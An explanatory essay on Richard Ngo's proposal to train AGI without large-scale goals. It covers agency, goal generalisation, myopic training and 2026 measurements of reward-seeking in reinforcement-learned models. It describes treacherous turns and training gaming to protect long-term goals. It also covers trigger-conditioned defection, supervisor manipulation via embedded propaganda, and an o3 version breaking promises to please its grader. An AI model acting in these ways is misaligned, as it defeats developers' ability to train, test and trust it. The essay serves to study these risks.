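# Training AGI Without Large-Scale Goals: Richard Ngo's 2020 Proposal

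## What did Ngo propose, and what counts as a large-scale goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans, or better, on a wide range of tasks. This definition is loose. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in the 2022 podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that the definition refers to a concept nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail.

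In September 2020 Ngo published "AGI Safety from First Principles", a six-part report on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The report defends what he calls the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build more intelligent AIs that do not want to obey them, humanity may become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo claims there is a significant chance that all four will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

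In making this case for danger, Ngo also suggests a possible way to avoid it, which targets the second premise. Developers might be able to train a highly capable AI that doesn't care about outcomes over large distances and long times. He presents this as a direction worth exploring, without offering a design.

### Why the size of a goal matters

The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to fill a warehouse with chairs would both do better with more money, better technology and nobody able to switch them off, even if neither valued these things for their own sake.

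Ngo accepts the thesis but argues that it leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from such subgoals, and which keep pursuing the subgoals even when the results are extreme. Gaining power takes effort now and brings benefits later. If taking over a data centre needs a month of effort, an agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to try, however clever it is.

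AIs could still gain power because they want it for its own sake or because humans give it to them. Ngo calls an agent influence-seeking if it pursues power, whether as a means or as an end. Keeping goals small removes the reason to want power as a means, but it does much less about an agent that wants power for its own sake. Ngo points out that such an agent need not plan far ahead. Humans conquered the world because many individuals each extended their own influence a little, without anyone planning the conquest over centuries.

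### Goals and the six traits of agency

An AI's developers may select it for doing well at something that the AI does not want. Ngo uses "design objective" for what the developers select for, and "the agent's goals" only for what the system itself is trying to achieve. Insects, for example, run complex societies on instinct, with no notion of what the society is for. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a high level, probably win by something similar to instinct. An AI whose design objective is to accumulate money could even trade shares superbly without any idea of what its trades do to society.

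Ngo finds three existing accounts of when a system has a goal of its own inadequate. Economists and decision theorists describe agents as maximising expected utility, but practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the description rules out almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. Ngo objects that this works only for someone who already has an idea of the system's likely goals, and nobody has one for a trillion-parameter neural network. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Ngo likes the attention to internal workings, but asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

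Ngo defines goal-directed agency as a cluster of six traits. For each trait, he describes how a system could be capable without it.

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AGI that learned only from abstract third-person data might have a sophisticated model of the world with itself left out. An advanced language or physics model could be like this.
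2. Planning: the system considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answerer might instead consider only plans that take one subproblem after another. Myopic training, which gives feedback one step at a time, is an attempt at such a restriction.
3. Consequentialism: the system chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also obey duties and refuse some kinds of reasoning outright.
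4. Scale: the system's choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long times. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore what its actions do in the long run.
5. Coherence: the system is unified behind the single plan it judges best. A person at war with their own impulses falls short of this, and so does a group of AIs whose members want different things.
6. Flexibility: the system adapts its plans as circumstances change. Where many AIs draw up a plan together, the one that carries it out may be unable to rethink it.

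Each trait is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is somewhat consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers according to traffic, and most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees. AGI is traditionally pictured as having all six traits in full.

When a commenter asked about the word "sensitive" in the definition of scale, Ngo replied that he meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes lead to different choices now. The commenter answered that sensitivity must then be a spectrum too, since an agent that once lets the distant future change a decision is very different from one that thinks of little else. So for safety, "no large-scale goals" has to mean too little sensitivity to make power worth pursuing, since it can hardly mean none. Ngo gives no way to measure that threshold.

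Some of his examples are also open to dispute. Ngo thinks a question-answering system could do without planning or consequentialism. *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, a critique of the report on the forum LessWrong, reasonably replies that anyone may ask a superintelligent question-answerer how to bring about some distant result, and that a good answer requires it to plan on the asker's behalf. The system would then be able to plan even if the plan's success were not one of its goals.

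### The proposal

Alignment researchers commonly distinguish two ways that training can produce bad goals. Outer misalignment means that the training objective rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, if human raters reward answers that please them, successful training produces a system that flatters them. Inner misalignment means that the system learns goals other than those the objective specifies. A cleaning robot that has only earned rewards in one room might learn the goal of being in that room, whether or not there is anything to clean.

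Both problems are hard, and Ngo suggests that developers might not have to solve either. He treats the reward function as one of several tools for shaping a system, along with everything else about how training works. Developers could then look for training setups that favour agents which are very intelligent but "not very agentic". Such an agent might well learn a slightly wrong goal. But if that goal does not extend far beyond the current task, the agent has little to gain from deceiving its developers or taking over their computers, and the scale of its errors is roughly limited to the scale of its tasks. Developers would have to work out how far the AI's goals reach instead of which goals it has, and the proposal depends on whether that is any easier.

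Ngo also thinks most safety researchers would favour building less agentic AGIs first and using them to help align the more agentic ones that come later. The first systems would need to be safe and capable enough to do useful research, but not safe at every level of agency. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related claim that people could plausibly get the benefits of superintelligent AI without building the long-horizon planners that alignment researchers most fear.

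A system can lack large-scale goals because it has no agency at all, like a calculator, or because it plans, adapts and acts coherently but only in pursuit of small goals. On Ngo's list of traits, the second kind would score high on five and low on scale. One commenter asked whether Ngo had taken his argument from Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised older writers on AI risk for showing only that most *possible* agents of a certain kind would behave badly, not that anyone was likely to build one. Ngo said he had mostly wanted a better definition of agency, one that could describe "highly agentic agents without large-scale goals".

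This second kind of system is probably the one that matters for AGI. In the interview with Filan, Ngo mentions several ways of understanding generality, including the ability to act coherently on a task for days, weeks or months. An AGI in that sense can think about the distant future, so the hope has to be that it does not care about that future beyond what its task requires.

### Could intelligence come without agency?

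Ngo's case rests on the claim that agency is a set of capabilities that a system develops only if training selects for them, so high intelligence alone does not produce it. He could imagine language models learning from more and more data until they answered questions that no human can, without having any of the six traits. Similarly, the human visual system does very useful processing without being goal-directed in its own right.

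Ngo also draws support from Moravec's paradox, which holds that the skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AIs, and vice versa. Machines play chess well, for example, but for decades struggled to walk across a cluttered room. Goals and desires are old and deeply ingrained in human thought, while science is recent. If the paradox holds here, an AI that does scientific research may be easier to build than one with goals and desires. Ngo suggests that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to humans because evolution selected their ancestors for changing it. He also gives counterarguments, chiefly that training in open-ended environments rewards long-range strategy.

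*Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles* grants that a superintelligent system without agency is possible, but doubts that anyone will build one first, since learning through agency looks more efficient. It also objects that someone could connect a brilliant system with no goals to a mediocre system that has them. A second-rate trading program that consults a superintelligent question-answerer before each move becomes, in effect, a superintelligent trader. The comparison with the visual system does not answer this objection, because eyes and brains evolved together and nobody can remove one and fit it to something else, whereas a language model is easy to connect to another system. Intelligence and agency may still be separable in training, but the separation may not last long after the system leaves the laboratory, which counts against relying on less agentic AGIs to provide much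 extra time.

Ngo treated his Moravec argument as tentative. In 2020 he said he would be surprised if AIs became good at code and mathematics before agentic AGI arrived. By September 2021, in an exchange with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis "before the world ends", but not that one might design nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

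The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, has since been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians have confirmed it with several checking programs.

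In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) thinks that superhuman research arrived before agentic AGI, that is, before AI had broad autonomy in the real world. Williams suggests that AI models may now be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding, which is close to what Moravec's paradox predicts. If they are right, AI has developed in an order that would have surprised Ngo, and his argument is stronger than he thought.

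It is less clear how much this helps the proposal. Snider calls the ordering a coincidence, because the AI companies have been training their models for broad autonomy all along. The proposal needs someone to know how to keep agency low while capability rises, and nobody did that on purpose here. The AI also did not work alone. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The large-scale goal was Alpöge's, since he had planned from his student days to attack the problem over decades.

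Yudkowsky now sees the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces his argument that the same methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. An AI can pose that danger even if its own goals are very modest, as long as the people using it are ambitious.

### The Riemann hypothesis, the cup and the coffee

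In one thought experiment, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the scenario to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Bostrom made it well known. It looks like a counterexample to Ngo's proposal, since proving one theorem is a very modest goal. A commenter on Ngo's report raised the scenario and asked whether he thought the argument behind it was invalid.

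Ngo questioned what it means to "give an AI a goal". Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a mathematics problem, and during training it can only think, with no chance to seize more computers. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means possible, or the goal of solving them by thinking about them. Ngo would call only the first goal large-scale. The reward is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself determine which goal the AI learns.

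Ngo then conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad word, because the property he had in mind is partly about how an agent thinks about its goal. He gave the example of putting a cup on a table. A person with this goal takes for granted which cup and table are meant and what sort of actions are in question. If it turned out that the cup could not reach the table without world peace, the person would give up rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. Ngo attributes this to the context that concepts come with, rather than to good values, and thinks it is obvious when that context has changed drastically. On this revised account, a large-scale goal is one that carries a mental "ignore context" tag, as some humans' goals do. He thought bounded goals, which lack this tag, were more natural for tasks like managing one particular factory or solving one particular problem, but he was "pretty uncertain"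 which kind training would produce by default.

The commenter still objected that evolution did not train humans to launch rockets, yet they do, so an AI might likewise discover influence-seeking for itself. The commenter also asked whether relying on common sense to keep the goal in bounds assumes an AI that is already aligned. Ngo answered that it may be very hard to train an AI without some kind of common sense. He added that minds may not extrapolate to crazy edge cases by default, and that an AI learning to follow human instructions does well only if it understands what people mean by them.

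Ngo also gives the example of someone who wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by 1% by ordering ten. Even if money were no object, most people would never consider this, because they are thinking "get a coffee" and not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". If each order fails independently one time in a hundred, the chance that all ten fail is one in a hundred billion billion, and an eleventh order still improves the odds. An agent that cares only about that probability therefore has no reason to stop ordering. Ngo says that some people take the relaxed attitude towards all their goals, and asks why an AI couldn't. This is a fair argument that such an AI is possible, but it gives no reason to think that the training methods developers actually use will produce one.

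The Riemann problem has also been tested, in a loose sense. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee told Claude in earnest to attempt the hypothesis, some months before the successful proof. Claude failed, and improved a known bound on a related question instead. An agent with the bounded goal would behave this way, but so would an agent with the unbounded goal if it had no means of acquiring a solar system, so the test does little to distinguish them.

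Another commenter accepted Ngo's distinction but thought it was a difference in agency rather than in goals. The commenter compared a system A that tries to prove the hypothesis by thinking with a system B that first seizes power and converts the galaxy into a supercomputer. Both may have the same goal, but B has more agency, because it is certainly self-aware and considers more varied and sophisticated plans on a larger scale. If the difference lies in the goal, developers could in principle keep improving an AI's planning while its goals stay small, but if it lies in agency, better planning alone might turn A into B. Ngo had already partly conceded the point when he said that the property belongs to how an agent thinks as well as to its goal, and he lists scale among the traits of agency.

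## Why might large-scale goals arise anyway?

Ngo does not expect developers to train AIs on tasks as large or as long as the ones people most want done. Nobody can run a fifty-year training exercise, let alone the many thousands that machine learning would need. An AI could therefore come to care about the next fifty years only by generalising, which means applying what it learned in training to situations unlike those in training. Ngo thinks AIs are likely to generalise in this way.

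### Goals grow with concepts

Ngo's main argument is that an agent's goals refer to concepts it has, which may be concepts of outcomes, rules or even its own thinking. When those concepts extend to new circumstances, the goals do too. Evolution never favoured people for caring about events several centuries away or on the other side of the world, yet some people spend their lives trying to change the whole world through science, business or politics, and a few hope their influence will last for millennia.

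Garfinkel did not find it natural to call this generalisation. In an exchange reproduced in *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, Ngo answered with an example. Suppose someone has learned to want to be the most important person in their tribe, and discovers that there are a million tribes. They might still want to lead just their own tribe, or they might now want to be the most important person they know of, a far larger ambition. Similarly, someone who cares about "the future" may learn that it is much longer than they had thought.

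Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that evolution selected people's ancestors because they became important in their tribes. He argued that "seeks to become the most important person" and "seeks to become the most important person in their tribe" would have served those ancestors equally well, so which one a descendant has is "basically random". He added that the first is simpler and so perhaps more likely.

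Kokotajlo is surely right that no amount of reward can separate two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training. His argument that the unrestricted goal is simpler is weaker. That goal is shorter to state in English, but a person who has never met a second tribe may simply want to matter to the particular people they know, which could be easier for a brain to represent than importance in the abstract. Ngo's cup example supports this, since the concept there already includes the context. Which goal is simpler for a neural network depends on how the network represents goals, not on the length of the English phrase.

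Ngo suggests several ways an AI's goals might grow in scale if only its training environment had limited them. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes toward simulated objects to their counterparts in the much larger real world. An agent always rewarded for gathering resources might learn the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible". Agents that compete in a small arena might keep trying to beat each other in a large one.

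In 2023 Ngo proposed a more specific mechanism, value systematisation, in which an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they start with many separate moral intuitions and come to see them all as ways of increasing welfare. An agent may also prefer to keep the values it already has, which would work against systematisation. But systematisation is more troubling for the proposal than the tribe example, because an agent can systematise its values just by thinking about them, while the tribesman has to discover new tribes. Even if developers succeeded in giving an AI only small-scale goals, it might reason its way to a large-scale one.

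Ngo also used this kind of growth as one step in a longer argument about deep learning, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. In the hypothesis they defend, an AI might learn a wrong goal because something irrelevant happened to coincide with reward. If that goal then generalises to a broad scope, the AI has a reason to seek power after its developers release it.

Also in 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether long-term goals would arise only if training put them there, or would appear unless something prevented them. One reason to expect them is that goals do not have time limits by default. Wanting a clean room is simpler than wanting it clean only until five o'clock. But training penalises an agent that sacrifices reward in the current episode (one bounded run of a task, over which trainers count rewards) for something later. Carlsmith noted that this pressure could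 fail if the agent understands its situation, because it might score well now so that training does not change its long-term goal.

### What training rewards and what it misses

Ngo also worries about reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries things and training strengthens whatever led to reward. In a complex simulated world, an agent that thinks about the distant effects of its actions will generally do better. If it has rivals, it will need to plan further ahead than they do.

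The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of training. In the exchanges over his draft, Ngo said that competition between many agents in a virtual world would "almost definitely" push them towards agency. If developers trained an AI on language, then mathematics, then other kinds of information, the push could be very weak. Training a single agent by rewarding it for building interesting things might or might not push it towards agency. He suspected that making an AI agentic is nearly as hard as making it intelligent, so a slight push would not be enough.

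Kokotajlo was less confident that training on information would be safe. He imagined using natural selection to evolve an AI that predicts its surroundings and can move around. At first, selection would favour AIs that walk into a pitch-black hole, where nothing happens and every prediction is right. He thought enough selection would produce an AI that takes over the world and makes it simple and easy to predict.

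Ngo replied that this reasoning was "too high-level". He argued that it is not enough to show that world conquest would improve an AI's predictions. One must also show that training, during which conquest was impossible, gave the AI motives and skills that would later lead it to conquest. An AI with read-only access to the internet might never learn to use its ability to act for anything but scrolling. It might also learn the goal of understanding the world instead of predicting it, and in his view only prediction gives it a reason to take control. This standard of proof seems right, and it applies equally to the optimistic story. Kokotajlo still expected goal-directed behaviour to become more likely as training moved from stored text to browsing the web, then to editing it, then to controlling robots. Developers have since gone far in that direction, so Ngo's reassuring example of a system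 that only processes information covers less of current practice than it did in 2020.

Training may also turn useful subgoals into final ones. Resources and survival help with many tasks, so training could make an AI want them for their own sake, much as evolution made people want power even when they have no use for it in mind. People often keep accumulating money long after they have enough for everything they planned to buy. Such an AI could want resources without first having distant goals. But a desire for resources that formed in small tasks might stay small. An AI that likes to collect tools in a simulated workshop would not obviously want to control countries, unless it came to apply its idea of a tool or a workshop more broadly.

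Trainers can only penalise what an AI does in training. Ngo thought they could not stage the scenarios people fear most, such as a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on its developers. A simulation cannot include everything that would affect the AI's decision to turn on them. An AI with a bad large-scale goal might therefore go through training without having a chance to reveal it.

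Matthew Graves, another commenter, pointed out that many temptations are easy to stage. Trainers can put a simulated reward button within a simulated robot's reach and teach it not to press the button. They can create more realistic opportunities for betrayal as the robot becomes more capable. He thought the difficult cases involve a signal that trainers cannot fake. For instance, an AI could in principle behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Trainers could not test for this by showing it the factors, because nobody is known to have found them.

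Graves's reply weakens Ngo's argument but does not refute it, because teaching a robot to leave a hundred simulated buttons alone helps only if the robot generalises correctly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, hoped that developers would also train their models on real situations and penalise rare disasters heavily. He called relying on generalisation without this training "a pretty bad situation".

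### Does solving hard problems require consequentialism?

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim than any of Ngo's. He argued that to solve a very hard problem, a system has to search a vast number of possible courses of action for the few that achieve the desired result. He considered this search consequentialism, whatever the designers call the system, and argued that a powerful search will find ways around obstacles, including human ones. If he is right, developers cannot train a system to solve such problems without also training this dangerous kind of search.

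Ngo answered that a system could work out how to achieve a result without trying to achieve it. It might treat planning as a hypothetical exercise, as a historian does when asking how Napoleon could have won at Waterloo. Yudkowsky thought this made little difference. In his view, the machinery for finding plans is most of what makes an agent dangerous, and someone would need to add very little to carry out the plans.

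Even if Yudkowsky's argument is correct, it establishes only two of Ngo's six traits, planning and consequentialism. A chess program searches through millions of positions for a win, but its search doesn't extend to the next game. How far ahead a system has to search depends on the problem. Proving a theorem requires searching only as far as the end of the proof, so a system could be superhuman at mathematics without searching any further. A planner reforming a country's health service, however, has to consider consequences over decades. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to large-scale goals mainly when the task itself is large.

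### The market for long tasks

Ngo also expects that, if several training methods can produce AGI, economic pressure will favour those that produce the most agentic systems, because these will be the most useful. The broader a job, the more valuable it is for an AI to find ways of doing it that nobody specifically taught. He gives the example of an AI chief executive, which would need both the ability and the motivation to choose actions by their worldwide consequences over years or decades. He expects researchers to aim for this kind of generalisation.

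Some commenters doubted that the market would push this hard. The AI researcher Adam Gleave suggested that narrow AIs might become so good at training other narrow AIs that together they could soon do most valuable tasks without any one of them being general. Ngo found the idea coherent but did not think such systems would replace chief executives. Garfinkel pointed to self-driving cars, which seem to have been slowed by one death in a crash involving an Uber vehicle, although ordinary crashes kill about 30,000 Americans a year. Visible harm can evidently lead to caution despite market pressure, but an AI's large-scale goals might cause no visible harm until late.

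By 2026 there is good evidence of the trend towards longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models a set of mostly software tasks and measures how long each takes human experts. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

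*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about fifty working weeks, or between five and six doublings, so models would reach year-long tasks in about twenty months if the trend held.

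The speed of this trend is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AIs than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

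METR's standard tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which is rarely true of a chief executive's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A company may need ten years to find out whether its strategy was right. Ngo was correct about the direction of economic pressure, but developers do not yet have a good way to train AIs on the jobs for which he thought they would want AIs with large-scale motivation.

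A long time horizon is an ability, which is different from caring about distant outcomes. METR says the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can act alone. AIs usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up. A long task requires keeping track of earlier attempts, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. An engineer can spend two years on a bridge without caring whether the town beyond it prospers, and a model's score does not show whether it cares what happens to the software it works on.

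The ability to follow long plans still matters, because a model that loses track of its plans after an hour could do little to pursue a large-scale goal even if it had one. As models become able to follow plans for longer, that protection disappears and safety depends more on what their goals are.

An AI that can modify itself might also increase its own agency. Ngo notes that being more agentic helps an agent achieve its goals, so such an AI has a reason to improve its own planning. But this reason is weak if its goals are small. An agent that wants one coffee gains very little from planning much better. Self-modification could make an agent with large-scale goals much more dangerous, but it does not explain where those goals came from.

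A group of AIs could also have large-scale goals even if none of its members did, so developers could not establish that a group's goals are small by examining its members one at a time. Ngo thinks that a group of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members, especially if they had learned to cooperate in training. Competition during training might make the group less united, but it might also teach members to seek influence over one another. Ngo also sees an advantage in specialisation, because developers might be able to use parts of the group more safely than the whole.

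### What reinforcement learning has produced so far

Most of these arguments date from before anyone could test them on capable models. Two research efforts in 2026 looked at which motives reinforcement learning strengthens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward-seeking, meaning how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is difficult because a model motivated by pleasing the grader behaves identically to one motivated by doing what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

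The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They further trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers used training because a capable model might have disbelieved preferences stated in a prompt or recognised a test. They then compared how the copies behaved.

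They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish some coding work only by breaking an explicit promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. There too, later versions more often followed what they believed the grader preferred, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

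Other models may not develop in the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect when it repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

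The second effort asks why a trait spreads during training at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its general form reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly a piece of behaviour shows the trait, w is how strongly training reinforces that behaviour, and a bar marks an average. The first term describes selection. The trait spreads if it is correlated with reward, whether or not it causes the reward. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one round to the next. Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and training reinforces them with a weight of 0.6, against 0.5 for the rest. After one round, their share rises to about 54.5%. If the weights are equal, selection leaves the share at 50%.

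That is Kokotajlo's point about the tribe in mathematical form. If two goals earn the same reward in every training episode, selection favors neither, even if they would lead to very different behavior elsewhere. To test the equation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three of its internal features, holding the features' scores fixed so that only selection could change their average level. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average level moved, but not reliably with how far it moved.

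Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a broader framework for measuring such pressures, which they checked on several models. They want to let researchers test with numbers what they have mostly argued in words. For example, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. When developers add more games to training, an AI gets less practice at a trick that works in only one of them, but it can practice working out what the grader rewards in every game.

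The same motive could operate in thousands of different tasks and still be too short-sighted to count as a large-scale goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such an agent might try to please the grader in every task that developers give it, yet never care what happens after the task ends. On Ngo's account, it would have little reason to spend a month taking over a data centre.

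Højmark and colleagues distinguish this agent from one that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second agent could have the large-scale goals that Ngo worries about. They deliberately count both as reward-seekers, because both follow the grader while it is watching. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to give the model a different kind of choice, between reward now and influence after the episode ends.

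## Would training on short horizons keep goals small?

If rewarding an AI for looking far ahead teaches it to care about the distant future, an obvious way to carry out Ngo's proposal is myopic training, which rewards the AI only for its next step. But Ngo did not think developers should rely on it. In July 2020, two months before the report, he published "Arguments against myopic training", where he concluded that the method would make training much harder and that he could find no clear safety benefit to justify this.

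### Myopic training and myopic cognition

In reinforcement learning, the discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, and the same reward one step later is worth 8.1. In myopic training, as Ngo defines it, γ is zero, so each action earns credit only from the feedback on that step.

An agent trained this way never discovers that a sacrifice now led to a win later. To teach it anything useful, its supervisor has to build a judgement about the future into the immediate reward. Ngo calls this judgement the approval function, M(s,a). This is the score the supervisor gives for taking action a in situation s, without waiting to see what follows. The score can also cover the agent's thoughts, which Ngo counts as part of the action.

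Myopic cognition means making decisions without considering the long-term consequences of actions, however the agent learned to do so. A chess coach who grades each move immediately gives myopic feedback, but a pupil who wants good grades still has to think many moves ahead, because the coach does so when grading. Ngo complained that nobody had specified myopic cognition very well, and that people who wanted it tended to propose myopic training without showing why that training was needed.

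The essay *Non-myopia stories* uses the word differently again, calling a model myopic if its goals cover only the current training episode. A chess program that plans forty moves ahead to win one game is myopic in this sense if its goals do not extend to the next game. This kind of myopia is closer to what Ngo's proposal needs, and it does not require γ to be zero, since ordinary training already gives no reward for what happens after the episode.

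### Why short-horizon feedback can still reward foresight

Ngo's theoretical argument is that a trainer can convert any approval function into a reward function for a far-sighted agent, which will then prefer exactly the same actions. The long-run value Q of an action, for an agent that acts as well as possible, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation s' that comes next:

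Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a')

The maximum is over the next actions a'. (If chance affects which situation comes next, the right-hand side becomes an average.) Putting M in place of Q and rearranging gives the reward Ngo wants:

R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) − γ max M(s',a')

If the trainer gives the agent this reward, M satisfies the equation for long-run value. As long as γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, that equation has only one solution, so M is the agent's long-run value.

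Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has two possible actions. The supervisor scores the first at 10, and it leads to a situation where the best score is also 10, so its reward is 10 − 9 = 1. The second action scores 6 and leads to a situation where the best score is 5, so its reward is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The far-sighted agent values the first action at 1 + 9 = 10 and the second at 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. It chooses the first, just as a myopic agent does when it compares the supervisor's scores of 10 and 6. An agent that compared only the immediate rewards, 1 and 1.5, would choose the second. The myopic agent chooses the first because the supervisor's scores already include future rewards.

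Short-horizon feedback does not by itself exclude long-range planning. If the supervisor's scores depend on what an action will achieve in ten years, an agent may need to think that far ahead to score well.

The equivalence does not prove that the approval people would actually give is as dangerous as the rewards they would write. Alex Turner, who studies when reinforcement learning leads to power-seeking, pointed out that M could be a set of random numbers. Some reward function matches those numbers too, yet nobody expects an agent that acts at random to seek power. Turner thought approval would favour a power-seeking agent only if many separate judgements added up to a dangerous plan, and he was not convinced they would. Ngo replied that the judgements are not really separate, because the supervisor judges every action by whether it will lead to the same desired result.

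### What the supervisor has to foresee

Ngo's first practical objection is that the supervisor has to predict consequences that it could otherwise observe. DeepMind could train AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, with a simple reward for winning. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have been delayed by years or decades if its trainers had needed to understand the merits of each move. He also gives the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait to reward the agent until a good reply arrives, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email straight away.

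Ngo allows some exceptions. The handicap matters less for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. A supervisor can also judge some things immediately, such as whether an agent is making a manipulative plan, although it would help to see later whether the plan changes when someone watches more closely. For plans that take decades, any supervisor has to rely on predictions, because nobody can wait that long to give a reward. So myopic training is less of a disadvantage on the very long tasks where large-scale goals are the greatest worry.

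As a possible compromise, the supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions before approving or disapproving of each one. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. It makes the supervisor's job easier, but it also lets the agent influence the judgement of an action through what happens between the action and the judgement.

Ngo argues that an agent could manipulate even a supervisor who never looks at what happens next. Suppose developers train an AI to write bestselling novels, but let it write only one paragraph at a time to prevent manipulation. The AI plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, including the propaganda. The propaganda sways the supervisor a little, so the paragraph gets a slightly higher score, and training strengthens the AI's habit of planning to manipulate.

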